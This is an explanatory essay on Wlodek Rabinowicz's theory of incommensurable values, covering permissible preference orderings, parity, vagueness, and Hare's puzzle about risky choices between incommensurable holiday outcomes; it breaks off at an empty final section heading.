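# Wlodek Rabinowicz on incommensurable values, risk and sequences of choices

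## What does Rabinowicz mean by incommensurable options?

Wlodek Rabinowicz, born in Warsaw in 1947, is a Polish-Swedish philosopher and professor emeritus of practical philosophy at Lund University. He works on value theory and decision theory, and has long studied how to compare two options when neither is better and they are not equally good.

He calls such options incommensurable. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, instead applies the word to things that share no scale of units, even if one is better than the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) recommends her usage. Rabinowicz's sense is stronger, because the options don't even have a ranking. Standard theories of rational choice rule this out by assuming that, of any two options, either one is better or the two are equally good.

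His working example comes from "Incommensurability Meets Risk", a chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). Let *a* be a holiday in the Galápagos Islands and *b* a holiday in Peru, and let *a+* and *b+* be the same trips at a small discount. Clearly *a+* is better than *a*, and *b+* is better than *b*. But the destinations differ so much that a small discount on one does not make it better than the other. (The same four trips return as the possible outcomes of two risky actions in Hare's Problem.)

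The discounts show that *a* and *b* are not equally good. If they were, anything better than *a* would also be better than *b*, so *a+* would be better than *b*, but it is not. Since neither *a* nor *b* is better than the other, they are incommensurable. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz made it prominent in 1986 with a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, though versions about preferences go back to the 1950s.

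The weak point is the judgement that the discounted trip is not better than its rival. A sceptic can answer that we merely do not know whether it is better, or that the matter is indeterminate. The holiday example alone cannot rule out either reply.

### From fitting preferences to value

Rabinowicz uses the fitting-attitudes analysis of value, which goes back at least to Franz Brentano in 1889. It holds that a thing is valuable if it is fitting to favour it in some way. The relevant attitude for betterness is preference, so one item is better than another if one ought to prefer it. This "ought" applies to people who are familiar with both items, and it depends only on reasons of the right kind. A bribe for preferring the full-price ticket might give you a reason to prefer it, but it would not make the full-price trip better.

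The analysis of betterness would be circular if preferring *x* to *y* just meant judging *x* to be better. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, therefore treats a preference as a disposition to choose that is based on reasons.

Rabinowicz makes room for incommensurability by adopting Joshua Gert's 2004 distinction between preferences that are rationally required and those that are merely permissible, but he rejects Gert's formal model. Gert gave each item a range of permissible preference strengths, and counted *x* as better than *y* when the whole range for *x* lies above the whole range for *y*. In the example of the four holidays, the range for *a+* must therefore lie wholly above the range for *a*, and the range for *b+* wholly above the range for *b*. If the top of *a*'s range is at least as high as the top of *b*'s, then *a+*'s range also lies wholly above *b*'s, so *a+* comes out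 better than *b*. If the top of *b*'s range is higher, *b+* comes out better than *a*. Either result contradicts the example.

The trouble is that Gert fixes the permissible strengths for each item separately. Nothing in his model can express the demand that, however much one likes the Galápagos trip, one should like it more with a discount. Rabinowicz's remedy is to consider whole rankings. Take all the items under comparison, and let K be the class of every preference ordering of them that it would be permissible to hold. K must contain at least one ordering. Within each ordering, preference is transitive (if *x* ranks above *y* and *y* above *z*, then *x* ranks above *z*), and so is indifference. An ordering may be incomplete, with pairs that it leaves unranked. The value relations then follow from K:

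| Relation | What K must be like |
|---|---|
| *x* is better than *y* | Every ordering in K ranks *x* above *y* |
| *x* and *y* are equally good | Every ordering in K ranks them level |
| *x* and *y* are incommensurable | Some ordering does not rank *x* above *y*, some ordering does not rank *y* above *x*, and some ordering does not rank them level |
| *x* and *y* are on a par | Some ordering ranks *x* above *y*, and another ranks *y* above *x* |
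| *x* and *y* are incomparable | Every ordering leaves the pair unranked |

Items that are on a par or incomparable are always incommensurable. The term "on a par" comes from Chang, who takes parity to be a basic fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good, and does not accept that it can be analysed in terms of preferences.

Parity typically arises when a comparison has several dimensions and more than one way of weighing them is admissible. Suppose that only wildlife and history matter in a holiday, and that the Galápagos trip scores 9 for wildlife and 4 for history, while the Peru trip scores 5 and 8. A traveller who gives wildlife a weight of 0.7 and history 0.3 gets totals of 7.5 for the Galápagos and 5.9 for Peru. With the weights reversed, the totals are 5.5 and 7.1. If both weightings are admissible, K contains an ordering with the Galápagos on top and another with Peru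 on top, so the trips are on a par. Now suppose a discount adds 0.2 to *a*'s total under each weighting. The discounted trip, *a+*, is better than *a* because it beats *a* under both weightings, but it is not better than *b* because it beats *b* under only one. The small-improvement argument relies on this pattern. The scores serve only to produce orderings, since Rabinowicz's model does not assume that anyone can measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another.

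Incomparability is more extreme, and Rabinowicz is less sure that it occurs among things of the same kind. A person and a state of affairs are different kinds of things, and it makes little sense to prefer one to the other or to be indifferent between them. His possible examples among outcomes of a choice are tragic. One is Sophie's choice, in William Styron's novel, of which of her two children will live. The other, in the later chapter, is the painful deaths of one's two parents. Even in Sophie's case, he wonders whether a preference would be irrational or only morally wrong.

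The model yields fifteen possible relations, many more than the table lists. A person can have one of four stances towards any two items: prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no attitude that ranks them. Any non-empty selection of these stances might be the permissible ones. Twelve of the fifteen relations count as incommensurability, and four of those twelve are forms of parity. Some of the fifteen may have no real instances. One that does seem to have an instance, perhaps unexpectedly, permits either preference but not indifference. David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to Rabinowicz the comparison between analytic and continental philosophy, where one may prefer either but it seems irrational to be indifferent.

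The main advantage of this construction is that it derives the logic of value from the logic of preference. If every permissible ordering ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, then every one ranks *x* above *z*, so betterness is transitive. Rabinowicz concedes that this is also a weakness. Many philosophers hold that betterness is transitive as a matter of meaning, whereas the transitivity of permissible preference is only a very reasonable requirement. In *Value Relations Revisited* (2012), Rabinowicz tries to meet objections to the model by reinterpreting preferring *x* to *y* as favouring *x* more than one favours *y*. Since "more than" cannot be cyclic, neither can preferences of this sort.

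### Incommensurable options and preference gaps

Saying that two options are incommensurable is different from saying that a particular person has no preference between them, though the two are easy to confuse. Whether options are incommensurable depends on which preferences are permissible, and so on the whole of K. A person has a preference gap between two items when they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them.

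The traveller who gives wildlife a weight of 0.7 prefers the Galápagos to Peru, so she has no gap between them. She may also rank every other destination, and she makes no mistake in doing so. The two trips are still incommensurable, because someone else could permissibly prefer Peru. A person can therefore have complete preferences over incommensurable options. If a gap between two items is permissible, neither a preference nor indifference is required, so the items must be incommensurable. But two items can be incommensurable without a gap between them being permissible, since every ordering in K might be complete. Some gaps are mistakes, such as a gap between a trip and the same trip at a lower price.

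A gap also differs from indifference. An indifferent traveller is equally ready to take either trip, so a small discount on one will decide the matter, but it may not for a traveller with a gap. He sees reasons on both sides and has not balanced them. If he must choose, he will, but the conflict remains unresolved, so Rabinowicz does not count his choice as expressing a preference. Anyone who applies a result about people with gaps to everyone who faces incommensurable options therefore has to show, or assume, that those people have gaps.

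### Is it only vagueness?

John Broome, emeritus White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford, thinks that the holiday example and similar ones involve vagueness. On his view, "better" has clear cases and borderline ones, as "bald" and "red" do. One can make a vague word precise in several ways, called sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. On some sharpenings of "better" the Galápagos trip is better than the Peru trip, and on others it is worse.

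Formally, this looks much like K, with sharpenings in place of complete permissible orderings, but the verdicts differ. For Rabinowicz, it is false that the Galápagos trip is better and false that the Peru trip is better. For Broome, neither statement is definitely true or definitely false. Rabinowicz must also deny that either one trip is better or they are equally good, whereas Broome counts this as definitely true because every sharpening gives one of these results.

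Broome's original argument, from the 1990s, relied on what he called the collapsing principle: if it is definitely false that *y* is better than *x*, but not definitely false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is definitely better. The idea is that *x* has the higher standing of the two, which should be enough to make it better. The argument can be illustrated with versions of the Galápagos trip, ordered from dreadful to superb and each compared with the same Peru trip. Suppose there were a middle zone in which definitely neither trip is better. Because "better" is plainly vague, there should be borderline cases just above that zone, where the Galápagos trip is definitely not worse than Peru, but neither definitely better nor definitely not better. The collapsing principle makes the Galápagos trip definitely better in all of these cases, so none of them is borderline after all. Broome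 concluded that there is no such middle zone, only a band of vagueness.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, casts doubt on this argument and shows how to add vagueness to his own model. According to Qizilbash (2012), in *Incommensurability or Vagueness?*, Rabinowicz rejects a principle that Broome uses. The holiday scores show how incommensurability and vagueness could coexist. Suppose that an improvement to the Galápagos trip adds 2 points to its score under any weighting, and that every weight for wildlife from 0.3 to 0.7 is clearly admissible. The improved trip beats Peru under all these weights, but with a weight of 0.2 it would lose by 7.0 to 7.4. If it is unclear whether 0.2 is admissible, it is unclear whether the improved trip is better than the Peru trip or only on a par with it, though the Peru trip is clearly not better. The collapsing principle excludes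 this situation, yet nothing about it seems incoherent.

Others attacked the principle with counterexamples, and Broome now accepts one by Luke Elson. Elson prefers to holiday in large countries and cares only about size in this choice. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is not definite that France is not better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. In his own chapter in Andersson and Herlitz, Broome grants that the principle is not true in every case, although he finds Elson's preference contrived and thinks the principle may well hold for common comparisons.

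This leaves him without a proof that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and in 2022 he argues instead that the vagueness view explains more. *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (Elson, 2017) also defends the view on explanatory grounds, without the collapsing principle. Part of his 2022 argument is that as the versions of the Galápagos trip improve, they ought to come steadily closer to being better than the Peru trip. On the vagueness view they do, because more and more sharpenings favour the Galápagos. If there is a zone where definitely neither trip is better, improvements within it don't seem to bring the Galápagos trip any closer to being better.

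The other part is a puzzle, adapted from Jean-Paul Sartre, about a student in occupied France who can stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. Suppose he turns down a fairly safe passage on Monday, then accepts a more dangerous one on Tuesday. He has ended up with something definitely worse than he could have had. On Broome's view, every sharpening makes either the safe passage better than staying or staying better than the dangerous passage, so one of the two choices was wrong, even if nothing settles which. Rabinowicz answers that no permissible ordering supports both choices, since together with the obvious preference for the safer passage they would form a cycle. Broome replies that the student may have changed his mind overnight, and that reason does not forbid this. The reply has force, but it supports vagueness less than Broome suggests. He himself finds nothing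 impermissible in the student's regretting Monday's choice and leaving on Tuesday, so his view implies that one of the two choices was wrong but gives the student little guidance when he makes the second.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, answer the complaint about gradation more directly by arguing that incommensurability comes in degrees. Roughly, the larger the share of permissible orderings that rank *x* above *y*, the closer *x* comes to being better, and near the top of this scale *x* is "almost better". Unlike betterness, this relation can run in a circle. If there are a hundred items and a hundred permissible orderings, each of which starts the same list one place further along and wraps round at the end, then every item ranks above its successor in ninety-nine of the orderings, and the last item ranks above the first in ninety-nine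 as well. Hájek and Rabinowicz use this to block arguments that move through a long series of apparent improvements to a conclusion few people can accept. Their main target is such an argument in population ethics. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward. But they say that a similar argument for that conclusion, with weaker premises, remains, and that the proposal can resist it in a principled way only by giving implausible weight to the badness of inequality. Their objection concerns what the degrees can achieve in population ethics, and it doesn't affect K or the relations defined from it.

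## Can a risky action be better if it turns out better in no state?

In *Take the sugar*, Caspar Hare (2010) posed a puzzle about risk and incommensurable outcomes. A coin toss has determined which of two closed boxes holds item A and which holds item B, and you have a preference gap between the items. You then see someone put a dollar in the right-hand box. Hare asks whether you may still take the left-hand box.

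Hare's question is about rational choice. Rabinowicz asks instead which action is better, and he uses the four holidays as outcomes. A fair coin decides what each of two actions will lead to:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | *a+* (Galápagos, discounted) | *b+* (Peru, discounted) |
| Y | *b* (Peru, full price) | *a* (Galápagos, full price) |

In what Rabinowicz calls Hare's Problem, a coin toss determines where two actions, X and Y, lead. On heads, X leads to *a+* and Y to *b*. On tails, X leads to *b+* and Y to *a*. The two outcomes are incommensurable in each state, so X does not turn out better than Y in either. But both actions give an even chance of each destination, and only X comes with a discount. Rabinowicz holds that X is better.

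Anders Herlitz suggested to Rabinowicz how such a choice could arise. A travel company sells a package that leaves on Tuesday and a slightly more expensive one that leaves on Wednesday. The airline will fly to Quito, for the Galápagos, on one of these days and to Lima on the other. It has not decided which, and the two plans are equally likely. If you do not mind which day you leave, you seem to have no reason to pay more for the Wednesday package.

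Rabinowicz assumes that the choice of action does not influence the coin and that heads and tails have no value in themselves. He also judges actions *ex ante*, by all their possible outcomes and not only the actual one. He takes this approach for granted, but anyone who judges actions by their actual results will conclude at once that X is not better.

### The case for judging state by state

Both sides accept Dominance, the principle that an action is better than another if its outcome is better in every state. They dispute Complementary Dominance, the principle that an action is not better than another if its outcome is better in no state. If all outcomes could be ranked, "not better" would mean "at most as good", and Complementary Dominance would follow from the uncontroversial rule that an action is at most as good as another if its outcome is at most as good in every state. When outcomes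 are incommensurable, Complementary Dominance does not follow from this rule and needs a separate defence.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a principle of rational choice called Competitiveness. It permits an action if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. In Hare's Problem it permits both X and Y. Miriam Schoenfield reaches the same verdict in "Decision Making in the Face of Parity" (2014). She argues that a theory of choice under uncertainty should help people achieve what is valuable. On her view, if you are certain that X will bring about nothing better than Y would, a theory that still requires X goes beyond what you care about.

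Hare sets out another argument, which appeals to a better-informed version of yourself, though he ends up rejecting its conclusion. Suppose you have preference gaps between the Galápagos trips and the Peru trips. If you knew that the coin had landed heads, you would be comparing *a+* with *b*, and if you knew that it had landed tails, you would be comparing *b+* with *a*. You would have no preference in either case. So you can be sure, before you look, that your better-informed self would not prefer X, and it seems that you may defer to her.

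Rabinowicz considers a more general argument for comparing actions state by state. Its first premise is that, given a particular state, two actions compare in the same way as their outcomes in that state. Its second is that if two actions compare in the same way given every state, it seems they must compare in that way overall. Complementary Dominance would follow from these two premises.

Rabinowicz rejects the inference that if a relation holds between two actions given every state, it holds overall. His counterexample is a pair of bets on a fair coin, one paying $1 on heads and the other $1 on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses, so their outcomes are not equally good. But the bets are equally good before the toss, so the relation "not equally good" holds in every state without holding overall.

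The bets are also a problem for deference. Your better-informed self would not be indifferent between them, but you should be. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, consider whether a narrower rule of deference would avoid the problem, such as one limited to attitudes that settle what to choose. Suppose you may bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet at all. Your better-informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, yet at poor odds you should not bet. Defenders of deference therefore have to explain why you may copy your better-informed self's lack of a preference when you should not copy some of her other attitudes.

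Rabinowicz's example removes one general reason for believing Complementary Dominance, but it doesn't refute the principle, which concerns only the relation "not better". The two $1 bets comply with the principle, so a case against it needs a different argument.

### Switching the outcomes

Rabinowicz first gives an argument with strong premises. Each action generates a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. X generates an even chance of *a+* and *b+*, and Y an even chance of *a* and *b*. By the principle of Independence, replacing a prize in a lottery with a better one always makes the lottery better. Replacing *a* with *a+* and then *b* with *b+* turns Y's lottery into X's, so X's lottery must be better. If the value of an action depends only on its lottery, X is better than Y.

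But Independence is disputed. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people have preferences that violate it but do not seem unreasonable. Rabinowicz therefore replaces both premises with a more modest principle, Switch: swapping an action's outcomes between two equally probable states leaves its value unchanged.

Another action, Z, leads to *a* on heads and *b* on tails. Z is Y with its outcomes swapped, so by Switch the two are equally good. X leads to *a+* on heads and *b+* on tails, so by Dominance X is better than Z. Anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, so X is better than Y.

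Larry Temkin gave a very similar argument in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). He proposed keeping the state-by-state principle except where it conflicts with the principle that actions with the same lottery are equally good. He admitted that this was ad hoc without a justification.

Someone who keeps Complementary Dominance will reject Switch and say that Y and Z are incommensurable, because their outcomes are incommensurable whichever way the coin lands. Ryan Doody, who has written several papers on Hare's Problem, explains why an opponent of Switch might care whether the Galápagos trip goes with heads or with tails, even though this can seem odd. What you can know about how two actions will actually compare depends on which of their outcomes share a state, so swapping one action's outcomes between states can change what you can know. Each side can therefore reject the other's principle, and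 Switch needs some independent support.

An argument in Doody's own chapter in Andersson and Herlitz supplies some. It involves two buttons and a coin that has already been tossed. If you press the first button, you win the Galápagos trip on heads; if you don't, you win it on tails. If you press the second, you win the Peru trip on tails; if you don't, you win it on heads. Pressing neither gives the outcomes of Y, and pressing both gives those of Z.

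You can compare Y and Z through a third option, pressing only the Galápagos button, which wins both trips on heads and nothing on tails. Pressing only that button instead of neither adds a Galápagos trip on heads and removes one on tails, so you should be indifferent between the two. Pressing the Peru button as well removes a Peru trip on heads and adds one on tails, so you should be indifferent to that change too. If indifference is transitive, you should be indifferent between Y and Z. You never have to weigh the Galápagos against Peru, but you do have to assume that each trip is worth as much with the other as without it.

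This is a problem for defenders of what Doody calls the Never Worse Principle, the counterpart of Complementary Dominance for rational preference. Doody (2019) concludes in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory that obeys this principle will violate transitivity.

Francis and Gustafsson reach indifference between Y and Z without combining prizes. Adapted to the holidays, their argument adds a third outcome, *c*, a cancelled trip that is worse than *a* and *b* in every respect. It uses four gambles over three equally probable states:

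| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Gamble 2 | *c* | *b* | *a* |
| Gamble 3 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| Gamble 4 | *b* | *a* | *c* |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap between *c* and one of the trips. Since *c* is clearly worse than both trips, no swap involves incommensurable outcomes, and you should be indifferent to each one. By transitivity, you should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both lead to *c* in state 3, so you can ignore that state. In the other two states, each gamble gives an even chance of *a* and *b*, but gamble 4 reverses which state leads to which trip.

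The argument ignores a state in which two gambles have the same outcome, and this step relies on the Sure-Thing Principle. Allais's problem threatens this principle as well as Independence, so the argument brings back the kind of premise Rabinowicz wanted to avoid. (Francis and Gustafsson think that Allais-type preferences are irrational on other grounds.) Rabinowicz's own defence of Switch relies instead on K, the class of permissible orderings.

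### What else the agent could have had

Switch applies only if the *b* that Y leads to on heads is the same outcome as the *b* that Z leads to on tails. Rabinowicz rejects the objection that "Peru on heads" and "Peru on tails" are different outcomes, because the side of the coin has no value here and so there is no reason to include it in the outcome. What else the same action might have led to doesn't distinguish them either, since in both cases the alternative was *a*.

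A subtler objection is that the value of an outcome may depend on what other actions would have brought about in the same state. A disappointing result may be easier to bear if no other action would have given you a better one. Suppose X, Y and Z are all available. If you choose Y and the coin lands heads, you get *b*, while X would have given you *a+* and Z would have given you *a*. Neither is better than *b*, so you have nothing to regret. If you choose Z and the coin lands tails, you also get *b*, but X would have given you *b+*, which is better. The same difference arises when you get *a*. Z's outcomes may therefore be worse than Y's, and X could be better than Z without being better than Y.

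Rabinowicz leaves open whether such facts affect an outcome's value. He adds a fourth action instead:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | *a+* | *b+* |
| Y | *b* | *a* |
| Z | *a* | *b* |
| U | *b+* | *a+* |

U improves on Y in each state, just as X improves on Z. Someone who chooses Y now has the same reason for regret as someone who chooses Z, so the objection no longer distinguishes between their outcomes. Switch applies again, and X is better than Y.

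Herlitz pressed Rabinowicz on what this proves about the original choice, between only X and Y. Rabinowicz concedes that it proves nothing about that choice to someone who thinks an action's value can depend on the alternatives. Such a person can say that U restored the symmetry by making Y worse, and that without U, Y is still no worse than X. The concession does little to help Complementary Dominance, because that principle covers every choice, including the one with four options. But the verdict on Hare's Problem itself now needs the further premise that an action's value doesn't depend on the alternatives, which Rabinowicz simply assumes for the rest of the chapter.

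### Prospects, dominance and a pair of twins

Hare also cautiously favours X, but his theory, Prospectism, assumes much more than Rabinowicz's argument from Switch, which needs no numerical utilities. Prospectism uses a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, to represent each way of completing your preferences that respects those you already have. An action is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of these functions. Suppose that one function gives *a* and *a+* the values 10 and 11, and *b* and *b+* the values 4 and 5. X then has an expected utility of 8 and Y of 7. If another function swaps the values of the two destinations, X is still ahead by 1. In general, X's expected utility exceeds Y's by half the gain from *a* to *a+* plus half the gain from *b* to *b+*. This is positive on every function, so Y is impermissible under Prospectism.

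Hare also argues more informally that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, and that you have no reason to take the left-hand one instead. Bales and colleagues answer with a case about gift vouchers. After a fire, a charity offers you one of two boxes. Voucher A is for a shop that sells suits, and voucher B is for one that sells casual clothes. The right-hand box holds A, a suit and a dollar on heads, or B and a dollar on tails. The left-hand box holds B and a suit on heads, or only A on tails. You much prefer B with a suit to everything else on offer, so you should take the left-hand box. Yet if you consider the items separately, the right-hand box gives you the same chance of each item as the left-hand box, plus a dollar.

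This is a good objection to counting reasons item by item, but it doesn't affect the argument from Switch. If you swap the left-hand box's contents between heads and tails, the right-hand box is better on heads but worse on tails, so Dominance does not apply.

Ralf Bader gives a shorter argument than Rabinowicz's in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). One action stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely as the other to lead to something at least that good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. X and Y each have a one-half chance of something at least as good as *a*, and the same holds for *b*. But X has a one-half chance of something at least as good as *a+*, and Y has none. If stochastic dominance makes an action better, X is better. Rabinowicz accepts that this argument works but prefers his own, because the principle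 is much stronger than Dominance and Switch together and he doubts that it is as compelling.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, defend a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, which allows one lottery to be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. X meets this condition even if no state favours it, since *a+* is better than *a*. Francis and Gustafsson reject even Negative Dominance. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed package offers more pay and more holiday than the gamble does on average, although you might not prefer the package to either of the gamble's outcomes.

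In another chapter of Andersson and Herlitz, Katie Steele keeps the structure of Hare's Problem but replaces the two states with two people. The twins Pablo and Penelope matter equally to you, and A and B are, say, an opera ticket and a ticket to a sports match. Box 1 has A for Pablo and B for Penelope. Box 2 has B for Pablo and A for Penelope, plus a dollar for each. The boxes are transparent, so there is no risk. Neither box is better for either twin, but Box 2 is surely better overall.

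Steele's case shows that something can be better overall without being better in any column of a table. It does not settle Hare's Problem, on which she takes no side. She points out that a version of you who cared only about Pablo would have no authority over what you should do, whereas one who knew how the coin had landed might. The analogy therefore weakens the thought that X cannot be better if it turns out better in no state, but it does not answer the argument from the better-informed self.

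### Doody's reply

The strongest objection to the verdict on X comes from Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019), although he finds neither of the usual arguments for the Never Worse Principle entirely successful. He allows that in Hare's Problem you may have no reason to choose Y over X, so he constructs a case in which you do have reasons to choose the other option.

His chapter gives a version with round figures. Suppose the improvement in X is worth $20. You can either pay $2.50 to get X for certain or roll a die. If it lands on 1, you get Y. Otherwise, you get X without paying.

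| | Heads, die 1 | Heads, die 2–6 | Tails, die 1 | Tails, die 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | *a* + $17.50 | *a* + $17.50 | *b* + $17.50 | *b* + $17.50 |
| Roll | *b* | *a* + $20 | *a* | *b* + $20 |

Rolling has a five-sixths chance of turning out $2.50 better. Otherwise the outcomes are incommensurable, so rolling never turns out worse. Doody thinks rolling must be at least rationally permissible. Prospectism forbids it, because a sure $17.50 is worth more than a five-sixths chance of $20, which averages about $16.67.

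Switch leads to the same verdict as Prospectism, though Rabinowicz does not comment on Doody's papers, which appeared after he had essentially finished the chapter. Swapping the outcomes of rolling between the equally probable states "heads, die 1" and "tails, die 1" makes rolling lead to *a* whenever the coin lands heads and to *b* whenever it lands tails, exactly as paying does, so only the money differs. If the sure $17.50 is better than the chance of $20, anyone who accepts Switch must therefore say that paying is better than rolling, although paying can never turn out better and will probably turn out worse.

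This conclusion is harder to accept than the one about X and Y. People often reasonably choose actions that will probably turn out worse, such as buying insurance, but buying insurance turns out better in some state, and paying the $2.50 does not.

Doody shows that agreeing with Hare about X and Y while permitting the roll of the die violates transitivity. If Y gains a dollar, X is still better as long as its own bonus is larger. Now suppose that Y's dollar is replaced with a lottery ticket that has a tiny chance of a fortune, and that you would rather have the dollar. The ticket makes Y a little worse, but Y might now turn out better than X and will never turn out worse, so the compromise no longer requires you to prefer X. You should prefer X to Y with the dollar, and Y with the dollar to Y with the ticket, yet you need not prefer X to Y with the ticket.

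Doody thinks giving up transitivity is one of the more promising options for those who want to judge actions state by state. Rabinowicz cannot take this option, because betterness is transitive in any model built from K. If he keeps Switch, and the sure $17.50 is the better sum, he has to accept that paying is better.

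## Why does the state-by-state principle fail, and where does the explanation stop?

The argument from Switch will not persuade anyone who rejects Switch. In *Incommensurability Meets Risk*, Rabinowicz therefore looks for a fault in Complementary Dominance itself. He works out what K, the class of permissible orderings, must be like for the principle to hold.

In Hare's Problem, X's outcome is not better than Y's in either state. In terms of K, some permissible ordering does not rank *a+* above *b* (the outcomes on heads), and some permissible ordering does not rank *b+* above *a* (the outcomes on tails). Complementary Dominance then holds only if some permissible ordering does not rank X above Y.

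But different orderings may count against X on heads and on tails. A traveller who much prefers Peru thinks X turns out worse on heads and better on tails. A traveller who much prefers the Galápagos thinks the reverse. If everyone has complete preferences, everyone thinks X turns out better in at least one state, so there may be no one who has reason not to prefer it.

### Distances in a ranking

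It remains to show that each of these travellers should prefer X, even though each thinks that it does worse in one state. Rabinowicz works through three orderings:

| Ordering, best first | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| *a+*, *a*, *b+*, *b* | Favours X (first place against fourth) | Favours Y (second against third) |
| *b+*, *b*, *a+*, *a* | Favours Y (second against third) | Favours X (first against fourth) |
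| *a+* level with *b+*, then *a* level with *b* | Favours X | Favours X |

For the traveller who prefers the Galápagos, any numbers that match her ranking of the four trips make the distance that favours X greater than the distance that favours Y. The distance that favours X, from *a+* to *b*, is the sum of the distances from *a+* to *a*, from *a* to *b+*, and from *b+* to *b*. All three are positive, and the distance that favours Y is just the middle one. With the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, the distances favouring X and Y are 3 and 1. With 1,000, 999, 1 and 0, they are 1,000 and 998. The same reasoning applies to the traveller who prefers Peru, with the destinations swapped.

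Rabinowicz calls these ordinal distances. One distance is greater than another only if it is greater on every assignment of numbers that respects the ranking. Few pairs of distances meet this condition. For example, whether first place is further from second than second is from fourth depends on the numbers assigned.

The result holds for every complete permissible ordering. Y does better in some state only if *a* ranks above *b+* or *b* ranks above *a+*. Since *a+* must rank above *a* and *b+* above *b*, in either case the ordering must be one of the first two in the table. In all other complete orderings, Y does better in no state and X does better in at least one. So if K contains only complete orderings, all of them rank X above Y, and X is better. The same reasoning supports Switch. Anyone who ranks *a* above *b* finds that Y beats Z on tails by exactly as much as Z beats Y on heads,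 and so ranks the two actions equally.

The argument does not need measurable utilities, but it assumes that when people add up support across states, they give equally probable states equal weight and let the greater distance decide. Someone who only counted the states in which each action does better would rank X and Y equally in the first two orderings. That is a poor way to choose, since it would also rank a coin toss that could win a million dollars or lose one dollar as no better than not betting. The equal weighting is harder to separate from Switch, so the argument gives Switch only modest independent support.

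Defenders of Complementary Dominance have little reason to attack this step, though, because the principle is harmless for a person with complete preferences. They need a theory that lets a person judge heads by one ordering and tails by another. Hare formulated such a theory, called deferentialism, and then rejected it. Harvey Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, shows how much it would allow with the example of Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks and has preference gaps about many exchanges between them. Suppose she will win a hundred matchsticks if a coin lands heads and lose one if it lands tails. Deferentialism lets her give matchsticks a weight of 0.001 on heads and 0.999 on tails. The hundred matchsticks are then worth 0.1 and the single one 0.999, so she may refuse the bet, although it involves no marbles and no hard comparison.

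Another of Lederman's arguments applies directly to the state-by-state principle. In one game, Mira loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In the other, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. She is neutral about risk and values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last, so the matchstick game is worth nothing to her, the marble game is worth one marble, and she should prefer the marble game. Yet on heads the marble game leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles than the matchstick game would, and on tails with four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks. If she has a gap about both exchanges, she does not prefer the result of the marble game in either state. This is strong evidence against judging state by state, because each game taken alone is an ordinary bet involving only one kind of good.

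### When the coin is not fair

Bales and colleagues object that this kind of argument works only when the states are equally probable. With a biased coin, X still gives a better outcome than Z in every state, but Switch no longer implies that Y and Z are equally good. Rabinowicz points out that stochastic dominance has the same limit, because if heads is more probable, Y has a greater chance than X of leading to something at least as good as *b*.

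Rabinowicz replies that this is the right result. It is reasonable to judge X and Y incommensurable if the probabilities differ by more than a negligible amount, but X may still be better if they differ only slightly. He gives no figures, but a simple calculation, not his own, illustrates both claims.

Suppose that one permissible ordering comes from numerical utilities on which *a* exceeds *b* by *d*, and that each discount is worth *e*. Let *q* be the probability of tails. On heads, X leads by *d* + *e*. On tails, it trails by *d* − *e*. Its expected lead over Y is therefore

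(1 − *q*)(*d* + *e*) − *q*(*d* − *e*) = *e* + *d*(1 − 2*q*).

With a fair coin, X leads Y by *e*, however large *d* is. If *d* is 100 and *e* is 1, X ranks above Y only while *q* is below 0.505. For someone who prefers Peru just as strongly, X ranks above Y only while *q* is above 0.495. If both orderings are permissible, X is better than Y when *q* is between 0.495 and 0.505, and on a par with Y outside that range.

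The width of the band depends on how strongly people may prefer one destination, compared with what the discount is worth. If the earlier holiday scores are utilities, for example, the two weightings put the destinations 1.6 points apart, and the discount adds 0.2. If all admissible weightings lie between these two, X is better whenever the probability of tails is between about 44% and 56%. An airline's plans are never exactly equally likely, so it matters a good deal whether the band is this wide or close to zero.

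Under Hare's Prospectism, the band can vanish. If a person has gaps between the destinations, the utility functions that fit her preferences include ones with arbitrarily large *d*. Ittay Nissan-Rozen objected that Y therefore becomes permissible as soon as the person thinks one state even slightly more probable. This shows that Prospectism needs a limit on *d*, but it doesn't affect the verdict about the fair coin. Rabinowicz can accept such a limit, since K contains only preferences that it is fitting to hold, and it would hardly be fitting to care a million times more about the destination than about the discount. But ordinal distances cannot express the limit. To show that the verdict for X still holds when the coin is slightly biased, he needs measurable strengths of preference, which his argument for the fair coin did not require.

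### Travellers with gaps

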